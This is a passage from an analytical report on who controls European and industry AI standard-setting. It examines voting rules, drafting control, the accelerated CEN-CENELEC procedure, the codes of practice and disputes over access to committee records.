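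Civil society organisations have no vote in CEN, but they can submit formal opinions. In 2025 CEN received 57 opinions on all subjects, of which 38 were favourable, 15 unfavourable and four abstentions. CEN's technical bodies have undertaken to consider each opinion and reply to the organisation that sent it, particularly when it is unfavourable. An unfavourable opinion therefore obliges a committee to explain itself, but it does not count in the vote. Its practical use is as evidence. A Dutch consumer association, for example, can show it to the Dutch mirror committee, which does vote, and the Commission can read it before deciding whether to cite the standard.

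These opinions could be given more force without giving the organisations a national vote. For example, an unfavourable opinion from any of the four could raise the population threshold from 65 to 75 per cent. Germany could then block the draft together with either France or Italy. A single organisation would not have a veto, but the draft's supporters would have a reason to reach an agreement with it.

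### American limits on dominance

In the United States, ANSI's *Essential Requirements* forbid any single interest category, individual or organisation to dominate the process. They define dominance as authority or influence, through superior leverage, strength or representation, that excludes fair consideration of other views. Their numerical criteria for balance apply to the membership of the voting body: no interest category should have more than a third of the members for a safety standard, or a majority for any other standard.

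ANSI's rules do not bind JTC 21, and its limits apply to voting members rather than drafting experts, but they are useful for comparison. In the campaigners' sample, company employees had 38 per cent of the seats, which is over the limit for a safety standard. Company employees and consultants together would be over the limit for any standard.

The difficulty is in defining the categories. The basic ones are producers, users and general interest, and a bank that buys credit-scoring software is a user. A committee of 30 with ten software producers, ten companies that buy the software, and ten universities, consumer groups and others would meet even the stricter limit, but companies would hold 20 of the seats. ANSI's example of evidence for consensus is that a majority of members vote and at least two-thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions, approve. Under that rule, the 20 company members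 could pass a standard without any other votes.

Producers and buyers have some conflicting interests. A bank, for example, may want more documentation than its software supplier wants to give. But both may prefer the cheaper rule on how many applicants the software may wrongly refuse. ANSI allows standards developers to add interest categories for consumers, labour and the directly affected public, and a committee writing rules on credit scoring or hiring should use them.

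The developer also doesn't have to test for dominance unless an affected party complains in writing that someone dominated the process. A small group that wants a test therefore has to watch the membership list and submit a written complaint with names and numbers.

Balancing the interests on a committee can fail to protect its decisions if anyone can join the wider body that votes on them. In the early 1980s, a committee of the US National Fire Protection Association approved plastic conduit, or tubing for electrical wiring, for the association's model electrical code. The proposal still needed approval at the annual meeting, where anyone who joined the association could vote. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join and attend, and the meeting rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court upheld antitrust liability against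 one of the steel companies.

### Voting in chambers

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets standards for certified timber, protects minorities by counting votes separately in its environmental, social and economic chambers. Each chamber has a third of the voting weight however many members it has, so the economic chamber would gain no power if more timber companies joined. A motion needs majority support in each chamber.

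Within each chamber, the FSC also splits the voting weight equally between members from the global North and the global South. With 100 northern and 20 southern members, each southern vote would count five times as much as a northern one. An AI body could use the same rule to stop European and American non-profits from speaking for everyone else.

Packing a meeting achieves much less under this system. The steel companies' 230 recruits would all have gone into the economic chamber, where they could not have changed the votes of the other two. To influence those chambers, a company would have to place allies in them, for example by founding a friendly charity. The people who assign applicants to chambers therefore need at least as much protection from pressure as the people who count the votes.

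### Four voting rules for the Advisory Forum

The AI Act Advisory Forum is a good test case for these rules because the outline of its composition is public. The calculations below use ECNL's count of 36 non-profits among the 174 members. They assume that every member votes, that the 36 non-profits vote together and, generously, that all 36 represent the public interest. For the third rule, they also assume that the members are split equally between the commercial and non-commercial sides.

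| Rule | Needed to pass | What the 36 need in order to block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of all members | 88 votes | 51 allies |
| Two-thirds of all members | 116 votes | 23 allies |
| Majority on each of two sides, commercial and non-commercial | 44 of 87 on each side | 8 allies from their own side |
| Majority in every interest group, with non-profits as one group | 19 of the 36, and a majority of every other group | No allies |

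Under a simple majority, 88 members can still pass the opinion even if 50 others join the 36 non-profits in voting against it. A two-thirds rule helps the non-profits considerably, because 59 votes can then block the opinion, and they might find the 23 allies they need among university researchers and small firms.

With two chambers, the outcome depends on academics. The 36 non-profits would need at least eight of the other 51 non-commercial members to block a proposal, and the same number to get one through their own chamber. If each interest group had to agree separately, the non-profits could block a proposal alone with 19 votes, or with 18 if a tied group counted as refusing consent.

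Small organisations also miss meetings more often than large ones. If only members present can vote and ten of the 36 are absent, 14 votes decide the chamber's position. The rules of procedure should therefore allow written votes, or require a minimum attendance from each group before the chamber can decide anything.

### What a veto costs

If non-profits can block opinions with 19 votes, the same rule lets every other group block them too. A chamber of 30 large companies could stop one with 16 votes, even if all 144 other members supported it. Small chambers are especially risky. If JTC 21 had voted by interest group, then on the campaigners' figures seven of the 13 civil society experts could have halted a standard that the other 136 people wanted. A company could have gained a veto by winning over just seven people.

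Deadlock also doesn't hurt everyone equally. Under the AI Act, a missing standard deprives companies of an easy way to show that they comply, so they have some reason to want an agreement. But they also gain time if legislators postpone the duties while waiting for the standard. The campaigners report that the dispute over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management delayed the start of that work by more than a year, without a formal veto. Some of their interviewees suspected large technology companies of causing delays on purpose, but the report does not prove this.

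The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) had a similar experience. In 2017 its members called for a new policy on plantations that had replaced natural forest, but they did not settle the change to the cut-off date until 2022. The old rule stayed in force throughout, so the delay benefited members who preferred it.

A designer can keep the veto but limit the deadlock it causes. A chamber that blocks a text could be required to give written reasons and propose replacement wording within, say, 30 days. If a second vote also fails, the question would go to a fallback fixed in advance, such as a decision by the convenor with the chamber's objection attached. The fallback affects how people bargain. If the Commission would write a strict rule after a deadlock, companies have reason to compromise and consumer groups have reason to hold out. If the fallback is no rule at all, the incentives reverse.

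In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw argue that the Commission, rather than a committee, should preside over politically contested standards for digital products, in the form of common specifications. This would prevent any interest group from deciding the text by outnumbering the others. It would also remove the votes that national members can use to reject a bad text, so it depends heavily on how well the Commission consults.

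In the Advisory Forum, a veto would help less than the table suggests. The Forum's advice is not binding, so if an opinion were blocked, officials would have no advice and could still proceed. A simple majority with a right to attach a dissenting opinion serves the 36 better. Chambers make more sense in a body whose text takes effect, such as a standards committee or a certification scheme.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

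The most important voting rule now open for discussion is that of the standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which may not exist yet. On 24 September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were pressing ahead and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the name is tentative and that nobody has set out the body's enforcement powers.

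In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms. He expected most of the new body's funding to come from industry, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published the same month, argued that the success of such a regulator would depend on its design.

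The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. The White House told them to reach agreement within the industry before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Some company representatives still hope for a link with the government later.

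Besides its work on testing and incident reports, the authority would define what the companies' voluntary commitments mean in practice and set qualifications for auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The companies had published neither a board structure nor a voting rule when these reports appeared.

FINRA's by-laws offer a possible model for balancing interests on a governance board. They require public governors to outnumber industry governors and to have no material business relationship with the brokerage industry. The usual board of 22 has 11 public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive. Twelve votes make a majority, so the public governors need one more vote and the industry governors need two. If the chief executive sides with industry, the board splits 11 to 11 and neither side can pass anything without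 a vote from the other.

A two-thirds rule would not help critics on a board like this. A motion would need 15 of the 22 votes, so any eight governors could block it, and the ten industry governors could stop every new testing requirement. A two-thirds rule protects the non-profits on the Advisory Forum because they are a minority resisting texts that others propose. Critics on the authority's board would more often be asking for a new rule, so a simple majority and more seats would help them more.

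FINRA also reserves seats by size of firm. Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors, with three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large ones. A similar division would partly answer Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who accused the dominant American AI companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. It would also force the founders to decide who belongs. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, though the authority's standards could cover them later. Seats should still be available to companies that come under the rules later.

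Much would then depend on who counts as "public", just as the count in JTC 21 depends on who counts as independent. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the model evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Christiano is clearly an expert, but anyone applying FINRA's test to a public seat would have to ask whether his foundation post was a material relationship with the industry. Advisers would not normally have a vote, however. A public member also need not be chosen by the public or by civil society. A retired banker can be a public governor of FINRA, and a retired software executive could hold a public seat on the authority's board.

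Public governors would also have to do more than they do at FINRA, where the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, can reject rules and review disciplinary decisions. With no agency above the AI authority, a public majority would be the only check on the companies. A sensible minimum would be to let only outside organisations, such as consumer federations, universities and trade unions, choose the public governors.

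Critics may have more bargaining power over these details than the companies' lead suggests, because rivals who agree on common rules risk breaking antitrust law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked for a narrow waiver so that the leading developers can coordinate on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies seeking such exemptions. A 2004 US law already limits the antitrust damages that a standards organisation can face if it operates with openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus, but the law does not protect the participating companies. If the founders want the authority to qualify, they will need outside members with real votes, and a group invited to join can ask for the voting rule in writing before it accepts.

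## Deciding who writes the draft

Before a committee debates or votes on a text, its drafters have chosen which subjects it covers, which verbs create a duty and which options the other members will argue about. Balanced membership and a fair voting rule therefore do little for critics if a few people chosen by someone else write the text.

### The advantage of the first draft

Suppose a working group is writing a clause on hiring software. The first draft tells providers to "consider, where appropriate" whether the software shortlists some groups less often than others. A trade union expert wants providers to measure the difference and publish it. She has to persuade the group to strengthen the verb, remove "where appropriate" and add publication, while the companies opposing her need only say that the existing wording is good enough. If the first draft had required providers to measure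 and publish the difference, the companies would have had to argue for removing that duty, and the same members could easily have ended up with a different clause.

Lack of time adds to the drafters' advantage. By December 2025, the JTC 21 working group on risk management was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft. At ten minutes each, 400 requests would take almost 67 hours, or about 17 weeks of two-hour meetings held twice a week. A convenor with that much to get through will prefer comments the group can settle in a minute to proposals to rethink the purpose of a clause.

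Drafters also decide what to leave out. The same working group had set aside contributions towards a catalogue of AI risks to finish the main standard sooner, and planned to take them up in 2026 as a separate project. In July 2026 Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's site on standards, listed a checklist of AI risks as a technical report in development. Technical reports inform readers but set no requirements. If this is the same project, a company could follow the risk management standard without using the checklist.

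### Controls on the drafters

Small drafting teams are normal and useful because writing together is impractical for a group of forty. The full group can still keep control of the drafting team in several ways.

The group can start by choosing its own editors. When a convenor or a higher board picks them, members who dislike the result have nobody in the room to complain to. The group could appoint editors by the same consensus it needs for the text, for one draft at a time, and require at least one editor from outside industry for clauses that affect workers or consumers.

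A comment log lets commenters check whether the editors considered their objections. Standards committees already collect comments in a table that gives the clause, the objection, the proposed wording and the decision. The decision is often a single word such as "noted", with no reason given. If the editors had to give a reason for every rejection and send the log to everyone who commented, 500 rejections at three minutes each would take them 25 hours, which is little in a project that lasts years. The log would also help critics find allies, because they could see who else had objected to the same clause.

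Minimum review periods should reflect how much time the poorest members have. ETUC's representative said a standard took up to ten hours a month. At that rate, a reviewer with two weeks to respond has less than five hours to read the draft, consult colleagues and write replacement wording. Four weeks would be a more reasonable minimum. If the editors substantially change a clause after that, the review period could restart for that clause only.

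None of this helps much if the full group can comment on the drafters' text but can't stop it. A return rule might let any interest category send a contested clause to the whole working group, which would have to agree on it before the draft could go further. Companies could abuse this to cause delay, so each category might be limited to five returns per draft, and the group might have to settle them by a fixed date.

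### The shortcut of October 2025

The European standards bodies removed some of these controls when they fell behind on the AI Act. They had agreed to deliver the standards by April 2025, and the Commission later moved the date to August 2026. In April 2025 they were already saying that the work would extend into 2026 (Euronews, 2025). In a presentation to national officials that September, the JTC 21 secretariat projected the first deliveries for the third or fourth quarter of 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). At the time, the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, so companies might have had to comply before they had a standard to follow.

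The secretariat blamed the delay on the technical difficulty of the subject and the many experts who were new to drafting standards. It also said that building consensus and including different views "does take time". The Commission urged CEN and CENELEC to act on the delay.

On 14–16 October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out the main changes, which the table compares with ordinary practice.

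| Step | Ordinary procedure | Accelerated procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the draft | The working group's experts | For six of the most delayed drafts, a small group of "already-active experts" |
| Working group's part before enquiry | Agrees on the text | For those six, receives it "for information and final comments" |
| After a positive enquiry vote | Experts settle the comments, then national members hold a formal vote | Publication can follow without a formal vote |
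| Enquiry comments | Can change the standard before publication | Wait for the next version if there is no formal vote |

The boards wanted the standards to be available by the fourth quarter of 2026. They said they had consulted the Annex III organisations, that the public enquiry would stay open to everyone, and that JTC 21 would begin preparing the next version immediately after publication. There was a reasonable case for a smaller group. Commission officials said at the committee's November meeting in Copenhagen that a shortage of technical expertise had largely caused the delays, and the secretariat's remark about inexperienced drafters is consistent with this.

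Within days, leaders of several of the standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to return to the consensus process, according to *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), a report by the regulatory news service MLex. They objected to "handpicked experts" finishing the drafts, which they said broke the bodies' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. These leaders had been running the drafting and understood the work, but they also had a personal interest in keeping control of their projects.

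The standards bodies replied the same day that the departure from the usual process was exceptional and meant to deliver the standards on time, as MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports. They thereby conceded part of the complaint. Both sides could point to the rules. CEN and CENELEC's Internal Regulations describe a European standard as going through a public enquiry "followed by a Formal Vote", but *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, describes the bodies as relying on existing rules to shorten the procedure. People outside the committee cannot easily judge the complaint about handpicking, because the boards' statement did not say who would choose the drafters and reserved no place for consumer or labour experts.

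The requirement that the experts be "already active" brings in people who know the text, but a consumer volunteer who attends every other meeting is less likely to qualify than an engineer whose employer pays for attendance at every meeting.

Losing the formal vote affects a different group of critics, those who comment at the enquiry. Suppose the Portuguese consumer association submits perfect replacement wording, backed by twenty other organisations. If the national members approve the draft anyway and CEN-CENELEC publishes it directly, the association's clause can appear only in a second version, after companies have built their systems around the first. The association's best chance is now to persuade national committees to vote against the draft at the enquiry, though few will do so over one omission.

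### What ETUC and ANEC said

The trade unions and consumer groups were more restrained in public than the project leaders. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported in November that some experts had "expressed concerns" and that the chair of JTC 21 had prepared an implementation plan with the convenors and project leaders to take account of those concerns. ETUC runs the newsletter but does not treat it as its official position, and the editors did not say what the plan changed. A separate ETUC account, CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, described the measures after the Copenhagen meeting without approving or criticising them.

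ANEC's main statement of principle, made about the revision of the Standardisation Regulation, is that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness. After EN 18286 was finished, ANEC welcomed the standard as a stronger safeguard against "unsafe, unfair or misleading AI", but we can't tell from that praise what it thinks of the shortcut.

Their restraint has several possible explanations. Both organisations had experts in the working groups and may have expected to keep influence by staying on good terms with the chair. If the boards' account is right, they had also been consulted, though this does not mean they agreed to the decision. Or they may have wanted the standards finished, since workers and consumers gain nothing from a law that companies can't yet apply.

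The plan presented in Copenhagen suggests that the protest may have had some effect, or at least that the procedure was less drastic in practice than on paper. The new calendar still included meetings to resolve comments, though with strict time limits. According to the December edition of ETUC's newsletter, the risk management group was also still working through its reconsideration requests itself.

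The Commission gained influence in the same period. Its officials told the Copenhagen meeting that they would assess, before the public enquiry, every standard the Commission had requested. When they reviewed the cybersecurity draft, they listed the improvements it needed to become a harmonised standard, and the drafting team began what the newsletter calls a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". Commission officials don't write the text, but they can get a draft rewritten before the public sees it. An outside group that wants to change a draft may therefore benefit from writing to the AI Office before the enquiry opens.

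### The drafts in 2026

The full working group, rather than the small drafting group, agreed on the draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard. The agreement was unanimous and came on 14 October 2025, the first day of the boards' meeting. The public enquiry followed and closed on 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June, according to ANEC's account in CEN-CENELEC's newsletter. Digital Policy Alert gives a July adoption date, so the two dates may refer to different steps.

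CEN-CENELEC had the option of skipping the formal vote on EN 18286, but it announced the result without saying whether it had done so. About five months passed between the end of the enquiry and approval, which would have left time for experts to settle comments and for the Commission to check the text. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the standard a "fundamental step" towards compliance, and the Commission's citation in October made it the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. A consumer group that commented at the enquiry can still find out what happened to its comments by asking its national standards organisation for the comment table and comparing the draft with the published text.

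The boards did not name the six drafts that the small group was to finish, but CMS reports that they concerned the trustworthiness of high-risk systems, datasets and bias. The matching projects in JTC 21's programme include separate standards on datasets and bias, and a two-part trustworthiness framework. One part of the framework covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the other covers accuracy and robustness. Consumer and rights groups have most to say on these subjects. In November 2025 the committee planned to open the enquiry on the first part of the framework on 23 January 2026 and on the second on 11 February, and expected working drafts on datasets and bias around the turn of the year.

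In July 2026 Portail Qualité still listed the risk management standard and the trustworthiness framework as under development. The first standard to come out, EN 18286, was therefore one that a whole working group had agreed on. This shows that the broad process could produce a text that the Commission would accept. It does not prove that consensus is faster, because EN 18286 was well ahead of the other drafts before the boards intervened. Smith's blog post *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* described heated debates among the hundreds of experts over working methods and participation rules, and called them a genuine tension between meeting the deadline and getting sound standards with broad support.

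### The deadline that moved

On 19 November 2025, five weeks after the boards chose to move faster, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules that had made speed necessary. It linked their start to the availability of standards and other support, which could have rewarded companies for slow drafting. Legislators set fixed dates instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, moved the rules to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

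The postponement weakens the case for the shortcut but doesn't remove it, because companies need time to apply a standard after publication. If CEN-CENELEC published a standard on datasets at the end of 2026, a company selling hiring software would have eleven months to adapt. If the experts took another six months to settle enquiry comments, it would have five. A regulator might reasonably choose a weaker standard to give companies the extra six months. For AI in regulated products, the same delay would still leave more than a year, so there is much less reason to skip the comments.

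The boards described the measures as temporary but gave no end date. A body that adopts an emergency procedure should state in the decision when it will end. For example, the decision could say that the procedure lapses if legislators move the deadline by more than six months, unless the full committee votes to keep it. This would have returned the decision to JTC 21 in July 2026. Such limits will matter beyond AI if the Commission's October 2026 proposal to speed up all standards work becomes law.

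### The code for general-purpose AI

The AI Office used a different method for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Office invited applications, and about a thousand companies, academics, civil society organisations and others took part. It appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead four working groups on subjects such as copyright and reducing risks from the most powerful models. The chairs wrote the drafts, and nobody voted on the text.

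Work began with a plenary meeting on 30 September 2024. The chairs published a first draft in mid-November, a second in December and a third in March 2025. After each draft, participants sent written comments and discussed it in online meetings. They had two weeks to respond to the first draft. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the date set in the Act and about three weeks before the duties for new models began.

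Independent chairs solve one problem of a standards committee, because no company's employee controls the text. But thirteen chairs can't absorb everything a thousand participants send them. If each participant had submitted two pages on one draft, the chairs would have had 2,000 pages to read, or more than 150 each, before rewriting it. They had to choose whom to listen to most closely. The procedure partly determined that choice, because the AI Office held separate workshops, in addition to the working groups, where the chairs met the companies that develop the models.

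Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that this gave large technology companies privileged access. They said other participants mostly had to submit questions through an online tool during large meetings, where others could upvote them, and had little real discussion with the chairs. The complaint came after the third draft had made it optional for companies to assess some risks to fundamental rights.

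The Commission answered that all stakeholders had had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. That is accurate for the written comments and the working group meetings, but not for the workshops, which only model developers could attend. The Commission had a better defence in Article 56 of the Act, which lets the AI Office invite model providers to "participate" in drawing up codes, while civil society organisations and others "may support the process".

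There were also practical reasons to meet the developers separately. They know what tests cost and which safeguards they can build, and they won't discuss unreleased models in front of competitors and campaigners. Their access didn't give them everything they wanted, since Meta refused to sign the finished code. But when a developer tells the chairs in private that a test is too expensive, other participants can't dispute it, even though a university engineer might know of a cheaper one.

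The chairs could have reduced the harm while keeping the workshops. Within a week of each one, they could have sent all participants a list of the arguments made, leaving out trade secrets and, if necessary, company names. They could also have offered civil society groups meetings of the same length and marked the passages in the next draft that changed because of a workshop. A group that joins such a process should ask for these measures at the first plenary, before anyone knows which clauses will be controversial.

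### The code on marking AI-generated content

The Commission launched its next code on 5 November 2025. It covers marking synthetic images, audio, video and text in ways that software can detect, and labelling deepfakes. Before the drafting, the Commission consulted companies, public bodies, academics and civil society representatives from 4 September to 9 October.

The basic method stayed the same, with independent chairs, working groups and successive drafts. This time, however, the Commission divided the work between one group on the duties of companies that build generative systems and another on the duties of those that use them, such as publishers and broadcasters. Participants also had more than five weeks to comment on the first draft instead of two, from 17 December to 23 January 2026, although this period included Christmas.

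A small organisation would have found it easier to comment on this code than on the earlier one, but longer deadlines don't determine who may meet the chairs alone. The AI Act leaves that largely to the AI Office. The stakes may also have been lower, because a rule on watermarks requires less of a developer than an assessment of catastrophic risks. The code was ready by early summer, before the marking duties take effect on 2 December 2026, according to Mondaq.

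### The Council of Europe's closed drafting group

Governments can also exclude everyone else from drafting. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence admitted civil society organisations, companies and academics as observers. But in January 2023, the committee gave the drafting to a group open only to states that could join the treaty. Euractiv reported at the time that the United States had asked for this.

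The observers could still speak in the full committee's meetings and comment on the drafts it released, including a consolidated version in July 2023. But they could not hear which government had proposed a clause or why another had opposed it, so an observer who wanted to save a clause did not know which government to lobby. In treaty talks, negotiators usually put disputed wording in square brackets. If the published drafts had kept every bracket and shown the competing versions, outsiders could at least have seen where governments disagreed, without learning which side each was on.

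The closed group treated companies and campaigners alike, unlike the code's workshops. In practice, companies still had an advantage, since a large company can usually get a meeting with its own trade ministry. Civil society groups campaigned against a general exemption for the private sector, which the United States and others were seeking. The treaty that the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024 was a compromise. It covers public authorities and private companies acting on their behalf, but lets each state choose whether to apply its main rules to other private companies or address the risks they pose by other measures.

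## Opening membership lists, minutes and drafts

The Council of Europe's observers could not find out which government had proposed a clause. Outsiders know even less about JTC 21, because they can't see its minutes, its working drafts or the names of its experts' employers. Critics need these records because domination rarely shows in a finished text. The published wording could be the same whether a committee weakened a clause after a fair argument or because one company pressed for it.

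### What each record would show

Suppose a draft standard requires sellers of hiring software to publish how often their product shortlists men and women, and the next draft omits this duty. A reader who has both drafts can see the change. The comment log shows that eight experts from six countries asked for the deletion, and the membership list shows that five of them work for the same two companies. Without the membership list, the deletion would look like a compromise between countries. The minutes can show whether the trade union's expert objected and how the convenor responded.

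For consultants, the list also has to name the clients who pay for their time. Agendas are useful before a meeting, because a consumer group that can afford to send its expert to only one meeting in three needs to know which one will deal with its clause.

Without records, outsiders have to guess what small details mean. For example, JTC 21 held its February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office. When campaigners asked whether this was a conflict of interest, the European Commission replied that the national standards body hosting a plenary can choose the venue, and that the next one took place at the university in Bath. This is a reasonable answer, and the venue doesn't prove that Microsoft influenced the text, but public minutes would let people check whether it influenced the discussion.

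### Confidentiality rules in CEN and CENELEC

JTC 21 keeps its documents on an online platform that requires a personal login. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission explained that under CEN and CENELEC's Internal Regulations, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the work. In standards, "should" normally marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, but it would be risky for a member to leak a draft on that basis.

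Officials start each meeting by presenting a separate code of conduct, in which participants commit to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" when they use information that is not in the official minutes, unless the person consents. A consumer expert can disclose her own employer and can probably say that the group weakened a clause, but she can't tell a journalist that the engineer who proposed the change works for a particular company. If that company dominated the group, this is what the public would most need to know.

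The copyright policy gives CEN and CENELEC the rights to exploit experts' contributions, for the benefit of the national standards organisations. Contributors can still use their own material if this doesn't harm the exploitation of the common work. A tenants' association could therefore publish the wording it had proposed with little risk, but not the rest of the draft.

The Commission advises people who want to see the documents to join through their national standards organisation. That works for a group that wants to take part, but a journalist who joined to read the minutes would have to accept the rules against sharing them. The same rules apply to organisations that see drafts through partner or liaison status. Smith counts 17 such organisations in JTC 21 in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

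Some information is public. JTC 21 has a website and a LinkedIn group, and EU law requires the standards bodies to publish their work programmes. Drafts become available at the public enquiry. CEN (2025) reports that all its national members provide draft national standards to anyone who asks and that 31 of the 34 have an online platform for comments. Even so, an authorised distributor sells the enquiry draft of the quality management standard, CEN's *prEN 18286* (2026), as a PDF.

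### Reasons for secrecy

The usual reasons for secrecy are stronger for some records than for others. Experts negotiate more easily when they can suggest a compromise without committing their organisation to it. An engineer might admit in a meeting that a consumer group's test is affordable, but not if her employer could read this in the minutes. That is a good reason not to record who said what, but it doesn't justify withholding the agenda, the list of members or the group's decisions.

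Losing copyright income is a serious concern with publishing drafts, because a free copy of the last draft would compete with the standard that national organisations sell. Companies that want the presumption of conformity would still need the published text, which would limit the loss. Early drafts would compete less with the standard, and minutes would not compete with it.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for secrecy in a committee than in a test of an unreleased model, because few companies will reveal valuable secrets to more than 200 experts, some of whom work for their competitors. Security can also be a reason, for instance when a cybersecurity draft describes how to attack a system, but the committee can remove that passage and publish the rest.

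Data protection also limits disclosure. In *Commission v Bavarian Lager* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could withhold the names of people who attended a meeting because the beer importer requesting them had not shown why it needed them. But the name of a large company is not personal data, so a committee can publish that an expert from IBM attended without naming the expert. Naming a one-person consultancy identifies its owner, so these owners should have to agree to disclosure before they join the committee.

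### The complaint about JTC 21

In December 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory was finishing its report on JTC 21 and sent the European Commission questions. The Commission replied on 8 January 2025 that minutes and a membership list existed and that it had access to the list, but that it could not make them public because of data protection and copyright. Officials met two of the campaigners a week later.

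On 12 May the group sent the Commission a paper by an outside lawyer, who argued that the rule of law in the EU treaties also applies to standard-setting. The same day it filed a request under the EU's regulation on access to documents, asking for the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. An institution has 15 working days to answer such a request, extendable by another 15. The Commission replied after more than 15 weeks, on 28 August, that the department responsible "does not receive agendas and minutes directly" and neither held nor could access documents showing the affiliations.

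This seems to contradict the January answer, but both statements could be true. The list on the platform names national organisations, not employers. The minutes are less clear, because five officials from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act could open the folders where JTC 21's secretariat uploads them after each meeting. The regulation covers documents that an institution has drawn up or received and has in its possession. It is debatable whether that includes a file its staff can read on someone else's platform.

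Corporate Europe Observatory could have contested the refusal with a confirmatory application, which asks the Commission to review its own answer and can lead to a court case. It didn't, so no court has ruled on the question. Other groups in this position should file one, since it takes only a letter and keeps open the option of going to court.

The group had complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July, while its request was still pending. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, open the minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. Its legal argument relied mainly on two judgments of the Court of Justice.

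### What the two rulings held

*James Elliott Construction* (2016) concerned a youth centre in Dublin. The builder used crushed stone containing pyrite, a mineral that can expand, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The builder repaired the damage and sued the supplier. Their contract referred to an Irish standard based on a harmonised European one, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the Court of Justice could interpret a standard written by a private body.

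The Court held that it could. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law once the Commission has published their references, because EU legislation governs their content and the Commission requests them and carries out "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work. But it held that the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the supplier had broken the contract. The case did not involve a request for access to documents.

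*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned access to four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel testing. An American non-profit that publishes legal texts online and an Irish transparency group, Right to Know, had asked the Commission for them. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It held that the standards formed part of EU law, to which people must have free access, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Court did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards.

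The Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026, so readers now have strong grounds for requesting the text from the Commission instead of buying it. The ruling is less helpful to someone who wants to know why the committee rejected a clause.

The European Commission argues that a draft standard has no legal effects until the Commission cites the finished version, and that minutes never have any. In its view neither is part of EU law, so the 2024 ruling can't create an overriding public interest in disclosing them. This reads too much into the ruling. The Court held that legal effect was enough to justify disclosure, not that it was necessary.

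EU courts have sometimes required access to texts that were not yet law. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the General Court held that the Parliament could not rely on a general presumption to withhold compromise wording from closed negotiations on legislation. Citizens need to see such wording while they can still influence the result, and a consumer group would make the same argument about a draft standard. The Commission could answer that legislators make political choices and are accountable to voters, while JTC 21 is a private committee that doesn't adopt legislation. It could also answer that the regulation on access covers only documents held by EU institutions. The second answer is harder to overcome, because a court can't order the Commission to hand over minutes it doesn't have.

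### The inquiry and the decision

European Ombudsman Anjinho opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter containing 13 questions, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She found it difficult to reconcile the case law with the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for how the standards bodies produce their content. She also asked to inspect documents, including the names and affiliations of JTC 21's members. The Ombudsman can examine confidential documents that a complainant might not be able to obtain, but can't pass them on without the Commission's agreement.

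The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, four weeks after the deadline. It now accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail and reported that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. It listed improvements it had made after the 2016 ruling, including a handbook on standardisation, though the edition it cited dates from 2015.

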